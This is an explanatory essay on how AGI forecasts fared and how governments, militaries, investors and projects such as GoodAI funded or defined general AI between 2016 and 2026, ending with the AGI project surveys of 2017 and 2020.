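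AI has improved at paid work almost as fast as at mathematics. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as animating a video, designing a product or building a small game. The score is the share of projects in which people judge the agent's work to be at least as good as what a human professional delivered for the same brief. The best agent at the launch scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, and about 21 per cent for the next two models in its table.

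This result is evidence against the view that success on benchmarks would never carry over to work that clients pay for, but it falls far short of showing that AI can replace employees. Each project starts with a written brief and ends with a file, while most employees also have to find out what the client really wants, deal with colleagues and remember past mistakes. Even with the brief, the best model failed to match the professional on nearly six projects in ten.

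AI progress still surprises forecasters, even over quite short periods. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest software task an AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the starting figure as 1.5 hours and the experts' median forecast as 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

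### What has held, mostly in robotics

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a long list of dated predictions and promised to score them every year until 2050. Many named a year before which something would not happen. He predicted that before 2028 no robot would be helping elderly people in and out of bed, washing them and taking them to the toilet, and that none would be in regular use carrying parcels from a van to the inside of a front door. In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he declared both predictions safe eighteen months early because he had not seen even a reliable demonstration. He now thinks they were too optimistic.

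His view of robot hands has also held up. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, wrote that suction grippers had improved greatly in eight years while jointed hands had hardly advanced in ordinary use. The machine learning researchers of 2016 were more hopeful and expected a robot to fold laundry as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022. In November 2026, however, Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid running its models had picked and packed car parts at Mercedes-Benz with 96 per cent success. That was a proof of concept in a factory, but Brooks's predictions concern cluttered homes with stairs.

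His marking of his own predictions deserves some scrutiny, because a "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if progress is faster than he expected. Someone who thought robots would never improve could get nearly full marks. The predictions were still worth making, because company heads were promising the same things within two or three years.

He also gives himself credit for predicting that a "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would appear between 2023 and 2027, though he says he had no idea it would be language models. But language models are a form of deep learning. As he explains in the same scorecard, they are built from the same kind of network, with many more layers. He got the date of a big change right, but the field moved further into deep learning, not beyond it as his wording implied.

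Brooks also predicted that no American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo seems to have offered something very close to that for some time. Brooks replies that Waymo's cars are not really driverless, because remote staff advise them when they get stuck. This distinction is reasonable, and it gained some support in December 2025, when stationary Waymos blocked junctions during a power cut in San Francisco while they waited for human confirmation. But Brooks agreed to count services with remote staff when he assessed his prediction about fifty cities, and by that looser rule his 2032 prediction has probably failed.

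None of the 80 Fellows Etzioni surveyed expected superintelligence within ten years. They were right, since in 2026 no machine was far better than the best humans in practically every field. The rest of their forecast is not yet due.

### What nobody can mark yet

The even-chance dates of 2040 and 2061 have not yet arrived. Grace and colleagues' respondents also gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply by 2025. Machines did not, but that proves very little about the forecast, because an event with a 10 per cent chance should fail to happen nine times in ten.

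Some optimistic forecasts will soon reach their deadlines. Future Timeline (2018) reported a poll that SingularityNET, Goertzel's company, helped to run at a conference in Prague. Nearly 40 per cent of respondents expected AGI in five to ten years, or by 2028. The deadline for the AGI-11 poll is 2030, but its respondents could define AGI however they liked, so some of them could already claim to be right, as could Jensen Huang.

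In May 2022 Marcus made a forecast that was easier to check, offering Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that by the end of 2029 AI would still fail at least three of five tests: following a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a computer-checkable form. AI looks likely to pass the proof test but fail the cooking one. The result of the coding test may depend on how strictly "bug-free" is defined.

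Current expert forecasts still differ widely. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a system on sale that outperforms a professional in the top tenth at 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the human cost. Its experts gave 2050 as the median year in which most of the panel would agree that such a system existed, assuming this happens before 2100. The median expert thought that assumption 80 per cent likely to hold. Without it, the date with even odds is somewhere in the late 2050s. A different group of forecasters, described in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, had a median of 2030 for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task.

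The second group's forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks and too low on AI companies' revenue, and the group overestimated how much the public would care about AI. This short record is some reason to take its dates seriously. But a year of accurate benchmark forecasts is little evidence that the group can predict progress on jobs with no benchmark, and AI researchers' answers about those jobs have differed by seventy years.

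## How governments and investors judged the payoff, 2016 to 2018

Pentagon officials needed to know which research to fund more than they needed a date for AGI, so they asked JASON, a group of independent scientists that advises the US government, mostly on sensitive matters. In its January 2017 report, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence*, JASON advised the Defense Department to keep its AGI spending modest and to give significant support to AI that helps people do their jobs better.

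### What JASON meant by AGI

JASON used "AI" for programs that do particular tasks and "AGI" for a research area, with few people and little money, that wanted to build machines able to do any task a human might do. According to Secrecy News' *Artificial Intelligence "Jolted" by Success* (2017), which brought the report to public attention, JASON also thought an AGI would pursue long-term goals and form intentions of its own. A vessel that tracks submarines by following complicated rules about sensor readings is "autonomous" only in the way a thermostat is automatic. JASON wrote that such weapons were "not even a small step" towards a machine that sets its own goals.

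A program could do a very wide range of tasks on request without ever choosing a goal for itself, and the first successful language models did roughly that. JASON's definition of AGI made it easy to confuse intelligence with autonomy, as Etzioni had complained the public did. This may be one reason JASON saw so little connection between AGI and the neural networks that had transformed the rest of the field since 2010.

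JASON found "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI", according to ITPro's *US scientists rule out AI as a threat to humanity*. Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity* reported that JASON acknowledged looking only at unclassified basic research and being briefed mostly by academics. Motherboard raised the question of whether the military had a secret AGI programme. JASON more likely missed work inside companies such as DeepMind, which by then employed many of the leading researchers.

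JASON also said that AGI was much more visible than its size or success justified. The field's small size was poor evidence that it deserved less attention, because an unfunded field stays small whether or not its ideas are good. Its lack of success was better evidence, because by 2017 OpenCog, NARS and Numenta had little that would have impressed a military buyer, and JASON had no particular reason to think more money would change this.

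JASON did not put a figure on "modest" in its recommendation. The Pentagon's unclassified spending on AI was just over $600 million in fiscal year 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018). One per cent of that would have been $6 million a year, slightly more than Goertzel's plan for OpenCog would have cost. That amount could have doubled or tripled the budget of almost any group in the AGI community.

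JASON's other advice held up better than its verdict on AGI. It wanted the department to invest in the fastest-moving areas of AI, including deep learning, to save and label its large data sets, and to give researchers access to large banks of graphics processors. Data, processors and deep learning turned out to be the main ingredients of general-purpose models. An official who followed this advice and ignored everything with "AGI" in its title would probably have come closer to general AI than one who spent heavily on the AGI projects of 2017. JASON was wrong to treat the successful approach as separate from AGI, though it had noticed that the line between AI and "hoped-for AGI" moved every time AI had a success.

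JASON also had a serious reservation about neural networks. Engineers could not yet check them for reliability or work out why they failed, and JASON called the way they function "almost unknowably intricate". It thought this could hinder military use, above all in lethal systems.

JASON could only advise, but the Defense Department told Motherboard that it read and carefully considered all such reports. Steven Aftergood, who wrote the Secrecy News article, called them "often influential" and described them as a reality check for officials.

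### The White House reports

President Obama's science advisers had reached a similar view three months earlier. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defined general AI as a future system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. It described a "broad chasm" between narrow and general AI, and said that decades of attempts to reach general AI by expanding narrow systems had made little progress. It judged general AI to be at least decades away.

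In a covering letter, John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, called human-level AI very unlikely within 20 years, that is, before late 2036. Müller and Bostrom's survey, which the council cited later in the same report, gave median dates of 2022 for a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI and 2040 for a 50 per cent chance. A straight line between those points gives about 40 per cent by 2036, which is hard to square with "very unlikely", even though the definitions differ a little and the council warned that such forecasts were highly uncertain.

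The professional societies tended to agree with the letter. In *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AGI, collected several of the 161 public responses the White House received. The main American AI association wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery said that superhuman, broadly intelligent systems were decades away and might never arrive.

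The council concluded that concern about superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy. It argued that the government should do almost the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified: deal with present risks to security, privacy and safety, and pay for some research on longer-term capabilities. This argument works better for regulation than for a research budget, which depends much more on how soon AGI might arrive, as does Ng's comparison to Mars.

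The council did make a good general case for public money. A firm that pays for basic research bears the whole cost but shares the benefits with everyone, and it may wait a very long time for a return. The council cited estimates that total research spending was a quarter to a half of the level best for economic growth. The federal government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, and the council wanted more. The companion National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* told agencies to concentrate on areas where industry was unlikely to invest, including long-term, high-risk work.

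AGI fits that description almost perfectly. But the researchers whom officials consulted saw "no clear path" to it, and the plan set broad objectives without giving any agency a research agenda. Officials could have cited the plan to support funding AGI, but it didn't require them to fund it.

Officials also asked researchers how they would recognise that general AI was getting closer. Some suggested looking for systems that handled broader and less structured tasks, such as a robot that could do all the housework. Others suggested looking for a single method that replaced several, or for progress on transfer learning, in which a program applies what it learned in one task to another. The council's example was a program that learned to translate English into Spanish and could then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. Language models can now do all of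 these language tasks and have replaced many separate methods, but no robot can yet do all the housework. Two of the three signs have therefore appeared well within the 20 years, and the council's advice to keep monitoring milestones was among the most useful parts of the report.

### What the military paid for

Military research offices had supported general AI designs for decades, usually without calling them AGI. The research offices of the US Navy and Air Force had long supported Soar, a cognitive architecture that John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began in the early 1980s. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) describes Soar's purpose as providing fixed building blocks for agents whose abilities approach those of humans.

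Soar works by proposing actions and choosing among them. For example, when a simulated pilot meets an enemy aircraft, its rules might suggest both climbing and turning but give no reason to prefer either. Soar treats the deadlock as a new problem. It simulates each action, finds that climbing would expose its own aircraft, and turns. It then stores the result as a new rule, so that it can turn at once the next time. The same process can choose a move in a puzzle or a route through a building.

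The pilot example is close to a real case. In the 1990s DARPA paid for TacAir-Soar, a version of Soar that flew simulated aircraft in military exercises. An officer could judge whether it made a convincing opponent without an opinion on theories of the mind. Rosenbloom later built Sigma, which combined ideas from Soar with probabilistic reasoning, at an institute the US Army had founded at the University of Southern California. The institute made virtual people for training, so it had an obvious use for an architecture that joined perception, language and decisions. These were also application projects, but they needed a whole agent, while OpenCog's clients usually needed only part of one.

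DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines programme came closer to open-ended AGI research. DARPA (2017) announced it in March 2017, two months after the JASON report. The agency wanted machines that could keep learning while in use, retain their old skills and apply them to new situations. A network trained to recognise vehicles in the desert and then trained only on vehicles in snow tends to lose what it learned first, so engineers have to take the system out of use and retrain it on both.

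FedScoop's *DARPA wants to teach machines to handle new situations* reported that the programme would last four years, and the IEEE Signal Processing Society later counted more than 30 groups with grants or contracts. DARPA chose teams with adventurous plans. Its *Researchers Selected to Develop Novel Approaches to Lifelong Machine Learning* (2018) described a group at Irvine that planned to copy the way the brain divides memory between the hippocampus and the cortex, and one at Tufts that studied how salamanders regrow parts of the body, to make robots that could change their own structure. At Columbia, Hod Lipson's team trained a neural network to reproduce itself. This is difficult because the network changes as it learns, so what it has to copy keeps changing. Hava Siegelmann, who ran the programme, said she wanted "paradigm-changing approaches" rather than incremental improvements.

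So the Pentagon was willing to take risks on some abilities that an AGI would need, but it did not pay one team to combine them all. Funding abilities separately avoids much of the partial-progress problem, because a programme manager can test, for example, whether a robot has forgotten its first task after learning a second. However, this approach depends on somebody guessing correctly which missing ability matters. Continual learning was a real gap, but researchers did not have to close it before building highly capable language models, which still learn mainly in separate training runs, much like the systems DARPA wanted to replace.

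### Europe's billion-euro brain

The Human Brain Project shows that governments would pay for very ambitious and very slow research if it had other justifications. The European Commission chose it in 2013 as a ten-year flagship with a planned budget of about €1 billion. Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain project in Lausanne, had proposed simulating the human brain on supercomputers. He and his partners promised better knowledge of brain diseases, new kinds of computers, and a unified picture of how the brain works.

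In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists threatened to boycott the Human Brain Project. They objected to its management and narrow aims, and many thought a full brain simulation was premature. After mediation, the European Commission and the project's partners reorganised the leadership and shifted the work towards shared tools and data. The project ended in 2023 without a simulated human brain. It cost about €600 million and produced detailed brain atlases, brain-inspired computers and EBRAINS, an online research service.

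That was more than twenty times what Goertzel had asked for. More than a hundred institutions took part, and nearly all of them could produce something useful to neuroscience or medicine even if the central goal failed. A team that promises only an AGI would have no such results to show, so the project is weak evidence that Europe would have paid for AGI. It does provide good evidence that a long wait for results did not by itself rule out public funding.

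### What changed in Washington

Official opinion reversed within eight years of the JASON report. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, with authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI and data centre companies. The New Lines Institute links the recommendation to a belief, now common among policymakers, that larger models and more computing power are the path to advanced AI. That belief gave officials something specific to fund. It would have been hard to write a budget in 2016, when researchers told the White House there was no clear path.

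In 2017 Secrecy News, a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, placed sentient machines "far over the horizon". By 2025 policy organizations were treating AGI as something to plan for. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Mitre told Congress that the government should prepare for contingencies such as a loss of control or a Chinese lead. That September the federation helped hold a forum at the Capitol on the warning signs of more general and autonomous systems, which it described in *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026). In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, the median respondent's best guess for AGI was 2032.

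As late as November 2019, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* put general AI many decades away. The AGI community could not have used what Congress would hear in 2025 to raise money in 2017.

### Investors in Prague

In August 2018 six technology investors and executives discussed "Investing in General AI" at a conference on human-level AI in Prague. According to Futurism's *If We Ever Want Artificial General Intelligence, Governments Need To Invest*, the panellists agreed that venture capitalists want their money back, with a profit, in five to ten years at most. Tak Lo, a partner at the start-up investor Zeroth.ai, said he liked general AI "as an intellectual, but as an investor not as much".

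Investors preferred AI companies that either had a good business model and used AI to solve a large practical problem, or had acquired a large, valuable data set to train their programs on. A start-up like OpenCog or NARS would have fit neither description. Marian Gazdik of Startup Grind Europe said that investors pay only when they can see the end of the tunnel, and that in AI the end was very far off. He also compared investors to sheep because they wait for someone else to make the first big move.

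In a poll at the same conference, nearly 40 per cent of respondents expected AGI by 2028, which was within the panellists' own time limit. The panellists either did not believe such forecasts or doubted that anyone could pick the right company, and both doubts were reasonable.

The panel wanted governments to pay for the early work and private investors to then take up whatever looked promising. Their example was flying cars, where companies relied on NASA and a public university for much of the basic research. But nobody on the panel had a concrete plan. Some suggested that governments give the money to private fund managers like themselves, who they said would invest it better than civil servants. Futurism's reporter noted that the panellists would benefit from this arrangement.

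Government and private investors therefore each looked to the other to fund AGI research. The White House had called the private sector "the main engine of progress on AI", while private investors said that only governments could afford to start. American officials did accept a duty to fund long-term research in general, but they did not rank AGI high within it, so researchers looking for AGI money got much the same result from both.

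The Congressional Research Service reported in 2018 that American technology companies had spent an estimated $20 billion to $30 billion on AI in 2016. That was at least 33 times the Pentagon's unclassified spending on AI. Very little of this private money went to people who said they were building AGI.

### What a distant fortune is worth today

The panel's reluctance follows from discounting. An investor who could earn 25 per cent a year elsewhere would want at least that from AGI, so the value of a future payoff shrinks with every year of waiting:

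value today = chance of success × payoff / (1 + annual return)^years

Suppose the first AGI will bring its investors $100 billion, and they discount future returns at 25 per cent a year. If the AGI is certain to arrive in 10 years, the payoff is worth $100 billion / 1.25¹⁰, or about $10.7 billion, today. If it is certain to arrive in 25 years, the payoff is worth about $380 million. With a 1 per cent chance of success, the two figures drop to about $107 million and $3.8 million.

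Goertzel had asked for $25 million. On these assumptions, his plan would have been a bargain for an investor who expected the payoff in 10 years, but an investor who expected to wait 25 years could not have justified even the first year's $5 million. The plan would have broken even with a wait of between 16 and 17 years. Two investors who agreed on the size of the payoff and the quality of the team could still disagree about whether to invest because one had consulted an expert who expected the payoff sooner.

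The next table starts from the 25-year case and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Value today | Compared with the 25-year case |
|---|---|---|
| None ($100 billion, 25 years, 25% a year, 1% chance) | $3.8 million | 1 |
| Payoff of $1 trillion | $38 million | 10 times |
| 10% chance of success | $38 million | 10 times |
| Wait of 10 years | $107 million | 28 times |
| Required return of 7% a year | $184 million | 49 times |

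The required return matters most here because the wait is long. Over 10 years, the same cut in the required return, from 25 to 7 per cent, would raise the value less than fivefold. The chance of success could matter even more than the required return or the wait, since nobody knew whether it was one in ten or one in ten thousand, and no survey had asked about a particular company's chances.

The 7 per cent was the standard rate, after inflation, that American budget guidance gave federal agencies at the time for judging public investments. A government using it could rationally pay 49 times as much as a venture fund for the same distant prospect. The calculation therefore supported the panellists' case, even though they were asking someone else to take their risk.

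Venture funds ask for returns as high as 25 per cent a year largely because most of their companies disappoint, so the rate already includes some allowance for failure. Multiplying by a 1 per cent chance of success as well counts some of that risk twice, which could help an investor who already wanted to turn down AGI justify doing so. At a rate of 10 per cent a year, with the risk of failure counted separately, the 25-year case is worth about $92 million, more than three times the cost of Goertzel's plan.

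The largest omission is any return earned before AGI arrives. Suppose a company working on AGI has a 20 per cent chance of selling its team and tools for $200 million after five years. Discounted at 25 per cent a year, that chance is worth about $13 million today, more than three times the $3.8 million value of the AGI. Early investors in DeepMind made their money this way, about three years after first investing. Other companies will pay for people who can build neural networks, and an unfinished general system may already translate or write programs well enough to sell.

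The calculation also depends on the investors collecting the $100 billion. Competitors might copy the system, later investors would take a share, and a government might take it out of private hands. But investors don't have to pay for all 25 years in advance. They can stop, as Thiel did when he dropped out of DeepMind's third round. Someone who puts in $2 million and can stop after a bad result risks much less than someone who commits $25 million at the start.

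The Prague panel was right about companies that have nothing to sell until they finish an AGI, but it wrongly assumed that every AGI company would be like that. The mistake was easy to make in 2018, because Goertzel and Wigmore's argument about partial progress implied the same thing.

### GoodAI

Marek Rosa, the Slovak programmer who organised the Prague conference, used $10 million of his own money to start GoodAI in 2014 and pursue AGI. He had previously founded Keen Software House, a Prague video game studio best known for *Space Engineers*. He did not need a return within ten years, a client for an application or approval from a grant panel.

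Rosa announced GoodAI in 2015 and published its first research roadmap in 2016, according to VentureBeat. The company wanted a system to acquire skills gradually, each building on earlier ones, as a child learns to count before learning to add. In its response to the White House inquiry, GoodAI argued that this would also be safer, because teachers who control the small skills a system later combines can better predict what it will do with a new problem. The argument is plausible for simple skills, but people often combine harmless skills in harmful ways, and a machine might too.

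In 2017 Rosa opened the research to outsiders through the General AI Challenge, for which he pledged $5 million in prizes. The first round asked for programs that could learn gradually and reuse what they had learned. The second asked for ideas on how to avoid a dangerous race to build AGI. Prizes appeal to a small funder because he pays only for results. But somebody still has to define the result, so a prize for progress towards AGI runs into the partial-progress problem again. Contestants also have to fund their own work.

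GoodAI later added ordinary grants. By about 2021 it had given more than $650,000, all of it from Rosa, to nine projects on subjects such as curiosity and learning from few examples. It supported university researchers, companies and individual students, and said it wanted to avoid bureaucracy. The average grant was about $72,000, enough to pay roughly one junior researcher for a year.

GoodAI's own main design was Badger, which it published in December 2019. A Badger system consists of many small units that share one learned procedure and solve new tasks by exchanging messages. GoodAI hoped the units could adapt to an ever wider range of problems without losing their old knowledge, which DARPA also wanted. Like OpenCog, Badger had many cooperating parts, but its parts were alike and the system was supposed to learn how they should cooperate, so nobody would have to adjust a dozen different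 components by hand.

Money limited Rosa's freedom. GoodAI had about 20 researchers and engineers, compared with the 33 people in Goertzel's plan, and $10 million would pay its team for perhaps five years. Rosa's successful game studio could extend that, but it couldn't pay for the computing power that large language models need. Badger did not become a route to AGI, and GoodAI had no outside investor who might have asked whether it should change direction sooner.

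When GoodAI turned to applications, it built on language models that much richer companies had trained. In 2024 it released Charlie Mnemonic, an assistant with long-term memory, and an early version of *AI People*, a game in which language models control the characters. Memory and continual learning had been on GoodAI's roadmap from the beginning, so the assistant continued its earlier research. *AI People* returned Rosa to the video game business, which had funded GoodAI.

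## Understanding minds or automating work: what projects said they were for

GoodAI wanted to develop general AI "to help humanity and understand the universe", according to its entry in the project survey by Fitzgerald and colleagues. Many AGI projects gave one of these reasons and some gave both, but the two imply different tests of success. A researcher who wants to understand minds needs a program that shows how thinking works, while someone who wants a useful machine can use a program that doesn't think the way a person does, as long as it does the work.

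### Testing a machine by the jobs it can do

Nilsson's 2005 article, "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!", proposed replacing the Turing test with an employment test. A machine would pass if it could do the jobs people do for pay, and researchers could measure progress by the share of those jobs it did acceptably. In lecture slides, Nilsson listed sample jobs, including meeting planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and roofer's helper.

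The mix of jobs matters because a program that can only talk might do much of a receptionist's job but can't carry shingles up a ladder. An early Foresight Institute post expressed doubt that any existing robot could come close to making coffee in an unfamiliar house, "much less the full Nilsson Test". In 2026, AI is still much closer to doing a programmer's job than a roofer's helper's.

Engineers could raise the share of jobs that machines can do by writing a separate program for each job, without getting any nearer to a general system. The share therefore doesn't reliably measure partial progress, which is what Goertzel and Wigmore had wanted. Nilsson asked instead for a single system that people could teach to do any of the jobs, but this brings back the problem of how to measure partial progress.

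In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That is a stricter test than Nilsson's. Suppose the economy has ten jobs, and a machine does six of them acceptably but only three better than people do. The machine scores 60 per cent on Nilsson's measure, but it probably isn't an AGI by the charter's definition. However, the definition does not specify whether to count jobs, hours or money. If those three jobs account for 60 per cent of all wages, the machine does outperform people at most of the work by value.

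The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) took OpenAI's charter to mean that the company wanted machines smarter than people. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* also defines AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work. In April 2026, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, published new principles. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), they put less weight on a future AGI and more on present problems. In the new text, *Our principles*, OpenAI still expects periods of cooperation with governments and "other AGI efforts" on safety.

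Writing for the OECD, the New York University computer scientist Ernest Davis pointed out that a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people did before. This complicates any comparison between machines and human workers. A washing machine, for example, would fail a test of scrubbing clothes on a washboard. An employer might therefore automate much of its work without any machine passing Nilsson's test for a single job. The test also doesn't measure whether AI makes human workers better at their jobs, which is the kind of AI JASON wanted the Pentagon to fund.

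### Programs that explain thinking

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, preferred to build AI with logic because success would show researchers how to represent the information a mind needs to achieve its goals. In a set of slides, he warned that a system based on learning or evolution "might achieve the human-level performance without the understanding".

Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, worked on AI to understand how minds work. In the 1980s he and Melanie Mitchell developed Copycat, a program that solved puzzles like "If abc changes to abd, what should xyz change to?" The obvious rule is to replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, but nothing follows z. One of Copycat's answers was wyz. It treated xyz as a kind of mirror image of abc, so it changed the first letter instead of the last and moved one letter back instead of forward.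 The answer had no commercial value, but Hofstadter cared about how the program found the mirror relationship, because he thought people make analogies in a similar way.

Hofstadter had little interest in programs that got good results by other means. For a 2018 article, he gave Google Translate an English passage about a couple who have two of everything, including "his car and her car". In French the word for "his" or "her" agrees with the car, not the owner, so Google Translate wrote "sa voiture et sa voiture" and lost the point of the sentence. A human translator would have added a word or two to show whose car was whose. Hofstadter concluded that the program was processing text without understanding it.

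Hector Levesque, a Canadian AI researcher, made a similar complaint in a 2013 lecture. His example was the question "Could a crocodile run a steeplechase?" A person thinks of the crocodile's short legs and the high fences and says no. A program can give the same answer with a simple trick, by assuming that anything it finds no record of is impossible. The trick would also give "no" for a gazelle, which could probably manage the fences.

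Levesque, Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed a test meant to defeat such tricks, the Winograd Schema Challenge. In one question, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too big, and the program must say what is too big. If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase, so a program can't rely on the rest of the wording. But by about 2020 language models were answering more than 90 per cent of these questions correctly. In a later paper with other researchers, Davis and Morgenstern accepted that the models had beaten the challenge, but not that they had common sense. Hofstadter was more shaken, and said in a 2023 interview that the new systems were undermining some of his core beliefs.

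Both men had underestimated how far systems they considered shallow could go. But better test scores can't refute their preference for explanations, because a model can solve the trophy question without explaining how a child solves it. Most of the money eventually came from people who wanted the work done and had no reason to mind the missing explanation.

### How the surveys found and coded projects

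In *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017), Seth Baum, who had helped run the AGI-09 questionnaire, tried to list every active AGI project and record its stated purpose. According to a summary by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which he directs, he searched the web and went through 11 technical surveys, eight years of the field's journal, seven years of conference proceedings and two online lists. He found 45 projects in 30 countries.

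Baum repeated the exercise in 2020 with McKenna Fitzgerald and Aaron Boddy. This time they also used suggestions from readers and searched Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They found 72 projects in 37 countries. They also rechecked 2017 and found that at least 70 projects had been active then.

They treated a project as active if it had shown any activity in the previous three years, even an update to its website. They left out deep learning groups that did not explicitly say they were building AGI, because these would have far outnumbered the other projects. For each remaining project, they read websites, papers and press articles and sorted what they found into categories. They used only explicit statements to classify a project's aims, so they did not record a company with a product to sell as seeking profit unless it said so.

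| | Category | 2017, first count | 2017, corrected | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All projects | | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| Institution | Private company | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| | University or college | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| | Company with publicly traded shares | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| | Nonprofit | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| | Government | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| | None | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Stated aim | Benefit humanity ("humanitarian") | 19 | 33 | 38 |
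| | Advance knowledge ("intellectualist") | 23 | 28 | 26 |
| | Benefit enhanced humans or machines | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| | Make a profit | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| | Protect ecosystems | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| | Help animals | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| | None found | 10 | 17 | 18 |
| Full-time staff | About 5 or fewer | 13 | 28 | 30 |
| | About 5 to 15 | 12 | 21 | 23 |
| | About 15 to 30 | 14 | 15 | 13 |
| | About 30 to 50 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
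| | About 50 or more | 4 | 4 | 4 |

All three columns use the 2020 coding rules. Some projects had two kinds of institution or several aims, so the figures for institutions and aims add up to more than the number of projects. The staff ranges are approximate because the researchers also considered money, publications and outside collaborators when judging size.

### How much the field had really changed

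The 2020 list had 27 more projects than the 2017 list, a rise of 60 per cent, but better searching accounts for 25 of them. Of the 39 projects that were new to the 2020 list, the researchers found 14 through Crunchbase, 11 through GitHub and one through a reader. With the old methods they would have found 46 projects in total, one more than in 2017.

In the first count for 2017, more projects aimed to advance knowledge than to benefit humanity. The corrected count reversed that order. Its new searches included a company database, and companies were more likely to say that they wanted to help humanity.

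The fall in university projects, from 21 to 15, looks more like a real change. It happened mostly because project leaders moved on or retired. Itamar Arel of the University of Tennessee, for example, had led DeSTIN, the vision system that OpenCog used, before he went to McD Tech Labs, the McDonald's unit trying to automate drive-through orders.

The 2020 list is certainly incomplete. The researchers searched mainly in English, and six of the projects they added to the 2017 count had not been publicly visible that year, so a similar number may have been hidden in 2020. Most of the missing projects are probably small, since only one of the projects added to the 2017 count had more than about 15 staff.

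Small projects matter less than their number suggests. If each of the 30 smallest projects had five full-time people, they would have employed 150 in total. The four largest (Blue Brain, the Human Brain Project, DeepMind and OpenAI) had at least 200 full-time people between them, and the true figure was much higher. All four said they wanted to benefit humanity, and the two brain projects also said they wanted to advance knowledge.

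### What a stated aim is worth

In 2020, 12 of the 15 academic projects said they wanted to advance knowledge, and 26 of the 45 company projects said they wanted to benefit humanity. Only three companies, AGi3, Curious AI and Xephor Solutions, said they aimed to make a profit.

The other 42 companies may still have wanted to make money, and Fitzgerald and colleagues warned readers not to conclude otherwise. An academic usually writes for grant reviewers and other researchers, who value knowledge. A company writes for customers, job applicants and the public, who would rather hear about curing diseases than about returns to shareholders. The pattern could therefore appear even if professors and company founders had the same private motives.

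Some of the coding also rests on very thin evidence, such as slogans that reveal little about the companies. The researchers coded Graphen, an American company that sells AI to businesses, as humanitarian partly because it said it wanted to "make an impact in real life!" They coded Xephor, which wrote that it wanted to help its customers become "innovation leaders", as seeking profit. They advised readers to treat the results on aims more loosely than the rest.

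They also found 39 groups that said they were working on AGI but showed little or no sign of doing so. These groups may have used the label because it attracted attention and because, by 2020, some companies thought it was good for business.

The survey's categories don't separate projects meant to understand minds from those meant to automate work. "Intellectualist" includes building an AGI for the achievement itself, which need not explain human thought. "Humanitarian" covers almost any useful purpose, including a machine that does everyone's job. The survey classed OpenAI as purely humanitarian because it wanted AGI to benefit everyone, although OpenAI's charter defined AGI by its ability to do paid work. It classed DeepMind the same way, despite the founders' strong interest in science.

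### Aim, funder and design

The individual entries are more informative than the totals when they also show who paid and what the project built, as with LIDA at the University of Memphis. Stan Franklin's group based LIDA on psychologist Bernard Baars's theory of consciousness, in which many unconscious processes compete for attention and the winner broadcasts its information to all the others. The group wanted "a full cognitive model of how minds work".

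But LIDA grew out of IDA, an earlier program that the US Navy funded through its research offices and used to match sailors to jobs. The D in LIDA stood for "Distribution", a reference to that work, until the group changed it to "Decision" shortly before the 2020 survey. Franklin's group could pursue both aims with the same design because a personnel officer has to notice what matters, weigh it and decide, and the theory tries to explain that process.

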